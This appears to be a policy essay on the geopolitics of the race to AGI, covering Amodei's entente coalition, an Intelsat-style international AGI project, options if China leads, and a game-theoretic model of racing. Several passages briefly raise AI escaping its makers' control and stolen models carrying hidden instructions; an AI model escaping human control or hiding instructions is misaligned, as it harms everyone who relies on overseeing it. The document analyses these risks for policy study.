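Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use military superiority to put pressure on other countries, and would offer a share in the benefits of AI to any that supported its strategy, much as the American "Atoms for Peace" programme offered civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. Amodei hopes that even the worst adversaries would eventually give up competing and accept the same offer. At best this would bring an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union fell.

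An authoritarian government would have good reason to distrust the offer, because Amodei also wants democracies to provide information and AI services that autocracies cannot block. He imagines every dissident having an AI adviser more skilled than Srđa Popović, who helped to overthrow Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* interprets the essay as a plan to use the benefits of AI to stop autocracies from competing, and then to use AI against them. A government that read the essay that way would expect to lose its AI programme and then power.

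The physicist Max Tegmark called the strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's geopolitical preferences. According to the extinction doctrine, a coalition that scales up quickly only reaches the danger sooner. Amodei could reply that democracies with a clear lead would have time to slow down, but they would first have to gain that lead.

Amodei described the coalition in more detail in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, about a week before the G7 met in Evian. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely, coordinate their safety rules and defend each other against hostile AI. They would build cyber defences and drones together and share intelligence collected with AI. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would start with democracies and admit other countries that met its standards,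 and staying outside would become steadily less attractive.

Members would also need safeguards against AI-powered repression at home. Amodei wants, for example, a ban on the government buying bulk data about its citizens from private companies. American law still allows this, so the United States would have to change its own rules to qualify. Amodei does not say in the essay who would judge whether a member met the standards. His proposal also promises members chips but no right to use a particular model, so it would not have protected allies from the order of 12 June.

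### The proposal at the G7

On 17 June, with that order still in force, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, asked G7 leaders to back an American-led coalition on AI rules and standards (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). They spoke at a private lunch attended by Trump and about a dozen technology executives. Quartz (2026) reported that Amodei wanted coordinated limits on chip exports to China and a shared system for controlling access to frontier models. He also asked for cooperation against cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

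Sam Altman suggested a permanent international body that would set testing standards and provide impartial analysis of risks. It could include countries that would never join an alliance against China. OpenAI's head of global affairs said that the foreign leaders accepted that Washington could take the main role, and that Mark Carney of Canada was among those open to the idea.

The lunch produced no agreement. Brookings (2026) argued that the G7 should accept the executives' offer of common standards but bring governments and civil society into the process and make the results enforceable. Otherwise, it argued, the companies would help write their own rules. On the day of the lunch, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for an AI organisation open to every country, an idea that became WAICO a month later.

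### An Intelsat for AGI

The most detailed design for a coalition is based on Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States had the technology and money to build the network alone. It chose to work with partners because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and did not want the telephone company AT&T to have a monopoly.

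The United States signed interim agreements on Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia in 1964. It had 60.1 per cent of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 per cent, so the United States also needed some European votes. If members could not agree within 60 days, some of these decisions needed only 8.5 per cent beyond the American share, so Europe could delay those decisions but not block them. Intelsat covered the globe by 1969. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40 per cent.

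Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this structure. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip industry. France is not on the list. Taiwan is also omitted, because this might make China more willing to join later. Members would pay one or more companies to build AGI and would ban frontier training anywhere else on their territory.

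The United States would own 52 per cent of the project and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Countries in good standing would share 10 per cent, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Releasing a model or changing its basic principles would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

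The second condition, that six of the nine founders agree, could be the only restraint on the United States. Companies can own shares but cannot vote. If they bought the entire 23 per cent and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, enough to pass the two-thirds mark alone. Forethought's draft treaty leaves out the requirement for six founders.

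The proposal also includes physical safeguards. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to switches to shut down the data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could unlock the model. But a model normally has to be decrypted to run, so a government that controlled a working data centre might copy it there.

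A country that stopped training frontier models would get cheap but restricted access to members' AI, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. If China stopped, it would have to trust that promise after giving up its best means of enforcing it, its own frontier models. A country that kept training would lose all AI-related trade with members.

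Washington would get money, talent and a secure supply of chips in return for giving up some control. It also depends on allies for AI far more than it did for satellites, which strengthens their bargaining position. But the military uses of AGI make sharing much harder. Intelsat's members also expected the American lead to shrink, so Europeans could accept poor terms at first and wait for better ones. The draft AGI treaty likewise postpones the permanent terms, until as late as five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. But by then the United States might be too powerful to need a new deal, so the commitment problem arises between allies too.

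### Projects without the United States

Middle powers have started to work together, though none of their joint projects yet aims to build AGI. In November 2025, France and Germany announced a "Frontier AI Initiative" meant to compete at the frontier, but they gave no further details at the time. *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like* (Hogg, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister publicly promoted an AI alliance with Germany in September 2026.

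The closest partnership so far is between Canada and the EU. At a summit in Montreal on 30 October, they announced a digital trade agreement, closer cooperation on regulation and plans to invest in digital infrastructure, according to *Europe and Canada Plot a Digital Alliance as US Ties Fray* (Scott, 2026). Carney said Canada was moving towards becoming the EU's first "associate member". *Canada to join European supercomputer program* (McLauchlan, 2026) reported that Canada will also join the EU's network of public supercomputers.

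In *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (2026), the Canadian business writer Don Tapscott supports a "Middle Power Charter" proposed by Canadian foreign policy experts, and wants it to cover technological sovereignty and AI governance. A charter could commit members to keep supplying each other if the United States cut one of them off.

A coalition of middle powers may be unable to afford a joint AGI project. Negele and colleagues cite estimates that a single training run could cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 if current trends continue, and Forethought expects $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The EU's entire €200 billion target might not pay for one run. The coalition would need a much cheaper method or American partners, who would probably want the kind of majority that Washington had in Intelsat.

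## What changes if an adversary is first

A Chinese breakthrough wouldn't have to be large to put China ahead. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, said in July 2026 that China was three to five months behind (Defense One, 2026). Jacob Stokes, the former White House official who wrote the CNAS report on AGI, thinks China could overtake the United States with a surprise advance, and points to China's progress in robotics. Washington would then face the choices Beijing faces now: catch up, steal, sabotage, attack, bargain or wait.

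### What Washington might do

CNAS advises the US government to hold an exercise on when and how it might stop China from developing AGI. Stokes wants officials to consider diplomacy, spying, cyberattacks and military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, and some strikes could come before the system is finished, according to The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026). He said the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence would justify such actions. He is advising officials to prepare for a decision, in which they would have to weigh the risk of a general war.

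A cyberattack looks like the safest form of sabotage. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes's view that it "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Bombing is simpler, since ordinary munitions can destroy a data centre, and Iran set a precedent in March 2026 when it bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Bombing data centres in China would be riskier because China, unlike those two countries, has nuclear weapons.

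Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run *Global Times*, responded to Stokes by threatening missile attacks on the American mainland, according to *Washington Think Tank Urges White House to "Consider Military Strikes"*, a report by the Taiwanese news outlet SETN. Hu doesn't speak for the Chinese government, but it would be under great pressure to retaliate for a strike. William Hartung, an arms analyst in Washington, told reporters that striking data centres over how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness".

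An American strike would do the most damage before China finished its system, but that is also when American intelligence would be least certain that the system was dangerous. Mazarr's objection to sabotage, that there are too many targets to hit without nuclear weapons, applies to such a strike too.

Theft is a better option for the United States than it would be for China. If American spies copied a Chinese AGI, American companies would have enough chips to run it on a far larger scale than its inventors could. If China published the weights, the United States would not need to steal them. Stokes thinks China's own alleged thefts would justify taking the technology, but he notes that for decades American intelligence agencies have not been organised to gather technological secrets. Engineers would also have to check a stolen model for hidden instructions before trusting it with anything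 important.

RAND's exercises give some idea of how officials would argue about an adversary's lead. Predd and colleagues report that players in the Two Moonshots scenario disagreed about exactly how a Chinese AGI would endanger the United States, and wanted the government to be able to tell quickly whether China's advantage would last. But in the scenario, American intelligence had reported only that China's leaders had decided to pursue AGI, so the players never had to deal with a finished Chinese system. Girven listed another scenario in the series, Cyber Surprise, among those due for later reports.

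### How allies would divide

If China had better AI than the United States, American allies would have to judge whether the United States could still protect them. If they thought it could, countries that feel threatened by China, such as Japan and the Philippines, would have good reason to strengthen their alliances with the United States. If they thought it couldn't, the same countries might give China some of what it wanted while they could still bargain. This would fit Stephen Walt's expectation that weak states side with a threatening power when they have no useful ally.

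In 2016 South Korea, an American ally, agreed to host THAAD, an American missile defence system with a radar that China considered a threat. China put pressure on South Korea by stopping group tours there and shutting most of the supermarkets in China owned by Lotte, the company that had supplied the land for the system. South Korea kept the THAAD battery it already had, but in October 2017 its government said it was not considering more, would not join a wider American missile defence network and would not form a three-way military alliance with the United States and Japan.

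Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origins of COVID-19 in April 2020, and China restricted imports of Australian barley, wine, coal and other goods. Australia didn't back down, and in September 2021 it announced AUKUS, a pact with the United States and Britain meant to provide it with nuclear-powered submarines. China had lifted nearly all the restrictions by the end of 2024.

Australia had several advantages. It is far from China, it could sell much of its barley and coal elsewhere, and China never restricted its iron ore because Chinese steelmakers needed it. AGI might weaken this last protection if it helped China find substitutes for its imports. China could also threaten to withhold the best AI, which an ally couldn't buy elsewhere.

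Some allies might respond by building nuclear weapons. In a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute, a South Korean research organisation, 76 per cent of South Koreans supported their country having its own. If AGI can't reliably find submarines and mobile missiles, even a small nuclear force would protect its owner from the worst threats. But China would see the force being built, and might attack before it was ready.

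European allies would be less exposed, because China has no claim to their territory. Many of their companies would probably use a Chinese AGI if it were cheaper or better, even if their armed forces avoided it. The allies would have much more to fear if China shared the system with Russia.

### The case that the winner's political system matters

The people living under the leading government would be most affected. In "AI-tocracy" (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman examined Chinese local governments' purchases of facial-recognition AI. Officials bought more of it after unrest, and these purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts also became more innovative, so repression and the industry reinforced each other. This is good evidence because it concerns effects that AI much less capable than AGI has already had.

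AGI could also make a government harder to remove. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders such as generals and ministers overthrew 205 of them, while popular uprisings removed only 32. A dictator's greatest danger has therefore been the people he depends on. If AI could do the work of soldiers, police and officials, he would depend on far fewer people. China's Communist Party already rules without competitive elections or independent courts, so it would face fewer obstacles than an American president who wanted the same control.

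The leading state could help other governments do the same. "Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI" (2023), by Beraja and colleagues, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than mature democracies to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest. The paper found no such pattern in China's exports of other advanced technologies or in US exports of AI. The imports coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' political institutions, although the decline may have had other causes.

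A Chinese AGI might also spread the Chinese Communist Party's view of the world. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require public generative AI services in China to uphold "core socialist values". In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as the American models it used for comparison. The centre is hardly neutral, but DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone can test them, and users can retrain them to remove much of the censorship. Users couldn't retrain an AGI that China kept on its own servers.

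Taiwan would face the most immediate danger. In *Red Kraken*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a war game in which an AI agent played China. The agent attacked the contractors that move supplies for the American military. When the American side kept spreading its defences over many targets, the agent tried to corrupt the data in the software that predicts demand and schedules cargo. Delaying American reinforcements might be enough to decide a battle for Taiwan, even if the attack destroyed nothing. The game suggests where a capable attacker would look for weaknesses, though it can't show that the attacks would succeed.

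A democratic Chinese leader would have less reason to want Taiwan, but China's claim to the island does not come only from one-party rule. The Republic of China, which governed the mainland until 1949, also claimed Taiwan. A democratic China might still want the island, but its citizens could at least openly debate whether it was worth a war.

### The case that it matters less

Research on war gives only limited support to the idea that everyone would be safer if a democracy reached advanced AI first. In "Kant, Liberal Legacies, and Foreign Affairs" (1983), Michael Doyle argued that democracies have kept peace with each other but have often fought other kinds of states. An American lead is therefore somewhat reassuring for Japan and Germany, but not for China. In "Strongmen and Straw Men" (2012), Jessica Weeks found that civilian autocracies in which powerful elites could punish the leader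 were no more belligerent than democracies, while autocracies without such a check were more belligerent.

China has moved in the wrong direction by Weeks's test, which concerns how many people can restrain a leader. The country abolished its presidential term limit in 2018, and Xi Jinping has since begun a third term. But an elected president who used AGI to escape the control of Congress, the courts and his own officials would fail the test too.

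China's record on territory is less aggressive than its claims to Taiwan suggest. M. Taylor Fravel found in "Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation" (2005) that China had offered concessions in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949, often when its leaders needed calm borders to deal with trouble at home. Its last major war was with Vietnam in 1979. Taiwan fits this pattern poorly, because Beijing has never been willing to compromise on sovereignty there. China has also behaved more forcefully since Fravel wrote, particularly in the South China Sea. Still, his finding is evidence against the idea that a one-party state will take whatever it can.

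Beijing may also want something other than dominance from AI. According to JPMorganChase, the United States is betting that the best models will bring an insurmountable strategic advantage, while China is betting more on wide adoption and on putting AI into physical systems. A Chinese national plan from August 2025 supports this reading, since it aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 90 per cent penetration by 2030. A government with these priorities might use an early AGI mainly in factories and hospitals. But factories also make weapons, and China's aims could change once it had an unexpected advantage.

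A democracy can also abuse power abroad. Lindsey O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018) counts 64 secret American attempts to change foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. Some of the targets were elected, including Iran's prime minister in 1953 and Guatemala's president in 1954. American voters couldn't punish their leaders for operations they didn't know about. AGI could make such operations cheaper and easier to hide, since fewer people would have to take part. An AI-enabled coup could also turn a democracy into an authoritarian state after it had won the race.

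The argument from political systems is stronger on repression at home than on aggression abroad. There is good evidence that AI helps the Chinese government control its citizens and that autocracies seek out the same tools. It is much less clear that China would use an AGI more aggressively abroad than the United States would, except against Taiwan and the neighbours with which China has border disputes. Taiwanese voters therefore have more reason to fear China than the United States, though a Brazilian might reasonably fear both.

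### Harms that do not depend on the winner

Even if a democratic victory would be better, it would not prevent every harm from AGI.

| Harm | How much it depends on who is first | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship and surveillance | A great deal | China already has the laws and agencies, while a democracy would have to weaken its courts and press. |
| Pressure on Taiwan | A great deal | China claims the island and the United States does not. |
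| Rule that nobody can remove | Quite a lot | A one-party state starts with fewer checks, but a democracy could lose its own. |
| Terrorists using AI to make weapons | Little | The danger depends on who can obtain the system and how good its safeguards are. |
| War caused by the race | Little | Either country might attack if it expected to lose. |
| Loss of control of the system | Little | A system that escapes its makers could harm everyone. |

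The last of these could be the largest. As Hendrycks and colleagues argue, a superintelligence that escaped one state's control would endanger all the others, whether a friendly state or an adversary had built it. Tsinghua CISS, a university security research centre in Beijing, likewise holds that no country can manage the most serious risks alone, because AI-enabled cyber operations and biological research can spread instability across borders. In "The Corked Bottle", one of RAND's eight scenarios for a world with AGI, a large-scale malfunction leads the world to stop developing AGI.

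Which country gets there first might still matter if one country's companies were more careful. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, graded seven companies on safety. Anthropic did best with a C+, and China's DeepSeek and Zhipu both failed. But the institute acknowledged that its grades relied on public self-regulation, which is less common in China, where the government already regulates AI. None of the seven scored above a D for its plans to keep control of superhuman AI. On that evidence, American companies were ahead in safety, but not by enough to make it safe for the United States to get there first.

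The size of the lead could matter more than which country is first, because only a country that is well ahead can stop and test its system without being overtaken. An American effort to stay close behind China would therefore leave Chinese engineers less time to make their system safe.

### Racing as a prisoner's dilemma

The case for racing depends on how much a country would lose by coming second. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, put this into a simple model for RAND. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. Exactly one of them will build AGI first. The model has four numbers:

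- A is the value of being first.
- B is the value of being second.
- c is the expected damage to each country if either one accelerates, for example through loss of control or war.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still finishes first when its rival accelerates. It is below one half.

If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. When its rival keeps to the baseline, a country gains by accelerating if:

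(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is the increase in its chance of winning times the difference between first and second place. The right side is the added danger.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20, c is 10 and x is 0.2. If the United States keeps to the baseline while China accelerates, it has a 20 per cent chance of being first. Its expected payoff is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20 − 10, or 26. The other results follow in the same way.

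| | China keeps to the baseline | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps to the baseline** | US 60, China 60 | US 26, China 74 |
| **US accelerates** | US 74, China 26 | US 50, China 50 |

The United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma. The United States does better by accelerating whatever China does, getting 74 instead of 60 if China holds back and 50 instead of 26 if China accelerates. China faces the same payoffs, so both accelerate and get 50, although each would have had 60 if both had held back.

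Now raise the value of second place from 20 to 80 and leave everything else alone.

| | China keeps to the baseline | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps to the baseline** | US 90, China 90 | US 74, China 86 |
| **US accelerates** | US 86, China 74 | US 80, China 80 |

If China keeps to the baseline, the United States now prefers to do the same, because that is worth 90 and accelerating is worth 86. If China accelerates, the United States should still accelerate, because that is worth 80 rather than 74. This is a trust dilemma, a kind of coordination game, so good inspections could be enough to stop the race. With these numbers, the change to a trust dilemma happens when second place is worth about 67.

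Much of the disagreement about AGI is therefore about B. In the first table, second place is worth 40 less than the expected result of a joint slowdown, and in the second table, only 10 less. Someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner that the winner could disarm everyone else would set B closer to its value in the first table, or lower. Weisiger, who doubts that AGI could leave an enemy defenceless, would set it higher. Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy can be understood as a plan to raise B for the United States.

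### What else could change the choice

The two countries may not value second place equally. Suppose the United States values it at 80, because it has the chips to exploit a stolen system, while China values it at 20. China then accelerates no matter what the United States does, and the United States accelerates in response, ending up with 80 when a joint slowdown would have given it 90. To stop this race, Washington would have to make second place safer for China, not just for Americans, and a believable promise of restraint would do that.

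The model also assumes that a second racer adds no danger, so a country has nothing to lose by joining once its rival has started. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong. If a second racer added more than 24 to the damage in the first table, the United States would do better to hold back even while China accelerated. People who fear that competition between laboratories will cause a disaster may have something like this in mind.

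Time makes cooperation easier or harder depending on how close AGI is. In a version with many rounds, each round ends with AGI or with smaller gains from ordinary AI. If the countries choose a pace and stick to it, the joint slowdown holds when:

((1 − p) ÷ p) × ((0.5 − x) × (A − B) − c) < C − F

Here p is the chance that nobody builds AGI in a given round, C is a country's gain from ordinary AI when both hold back, and F is its gain when it accelerates alone. With the first table's numbers and a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, C has to exceed F by about 1.6 for an agreement to slow down to hold. If the chance is 50 per cent, C has to exceed F by 14. Such an agreement is therefore easier to sustain while AGI seems far away. Even then, the present market makes one difficult, because a company that releases better models sooner usually earns more, which makes F larger than C.

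Countries can do better if they remember what happened in earlier rounds. Each could promise to hold back until the other cheats and then accelerate permanently. This can work if AGI is far enough away, both countries gain more from ordinary AI by going slowly together than by racing, and each can tell when the other cheats.

Root reaches a bleaker result with a different set of games. Cooperation gives the United States and China the most economic growth, but in a single round each does better by sabotaging the other. Wonder weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike make the rivalry worse. Abraham and colleagues find that repetition can help, however, so a longer contest would not necessarily be calmer. In Root's games, the two countries have reason to cooperate only when he adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both, such as misuse, loss of control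 and the spread of AI to others. Even then, they cooperate to keep AGI from spreading.

None of these numbers comes from observation. A person can justify racing or restraint by choosing the value of B or c, and two governments may choose different values after reading the same intelligence. The models are still useful because, to apply them, someone who favours a race must say how bad second place would be and how much danger they would accept to avoid it.

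### Critics of the case for racing

A common argument for racing is that China will build AGI as fast as it can whatever the United States does, so the United States has to build it faster. Critics object that American policy influences what China does. An American programme that aims at military superiority gives Beijing reason to expect that second place will be terrible. If that lowers China's estimate of B in the model from 80 to 20, a country that would have joined a slowdown starts to race, and American supporters of racing can then cite China's response as proof that they were right.

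Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea to a fairly small group of people in American policy and research. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, the Biden administration imposed broad controls on China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Several people who had worked on AI risk or security helped establish them. Concern about AGI spread among senior officials after ChatGPT's release. Washington therefore began to restrict China's AI industry before there was much sign of a Chinese sprint to AGI, though this doesn't make the concern mistaken.

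The United States tightened its chip export controls again on 2 December 2024. China responded the next day by banning exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, to the United States. The controls also gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to design their own chips. Measuring only how much the controls slow China's AI leaves out these drawbacks.

Even if the United States reached AGI first, its rivals would know that AGI was possible and could try to copy it unless the United States acted to stop them. Stopping them would require sabotage, force or an agreement, all of which are also available before a race. Anyone who favours racing therefore has to explain what the winner would do with its lead.

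Anthropic argues that a lead of 12 to 24 months would strengthen efforts to work with Chinese experts on safety, and that China is close behind partly because the United States has failed to stop chip smuggling and distillation. The company would benefit commercially if Washington held back its Chinese competitors, but its argument is worth considering. A rival that can't win may prefer an agreement to spending heavily and losing, but it may also decide to act before the lead becomes decisive.

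The critics' argument is weakest if China would race regardless of what the United States did. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, because some Chinese companies want AI that improves itself, while the government seems more interested in spreading AI through the economy. An American offer to slow down would test which of these matters more, provided that Washington could verify China's reply before losing its lead.
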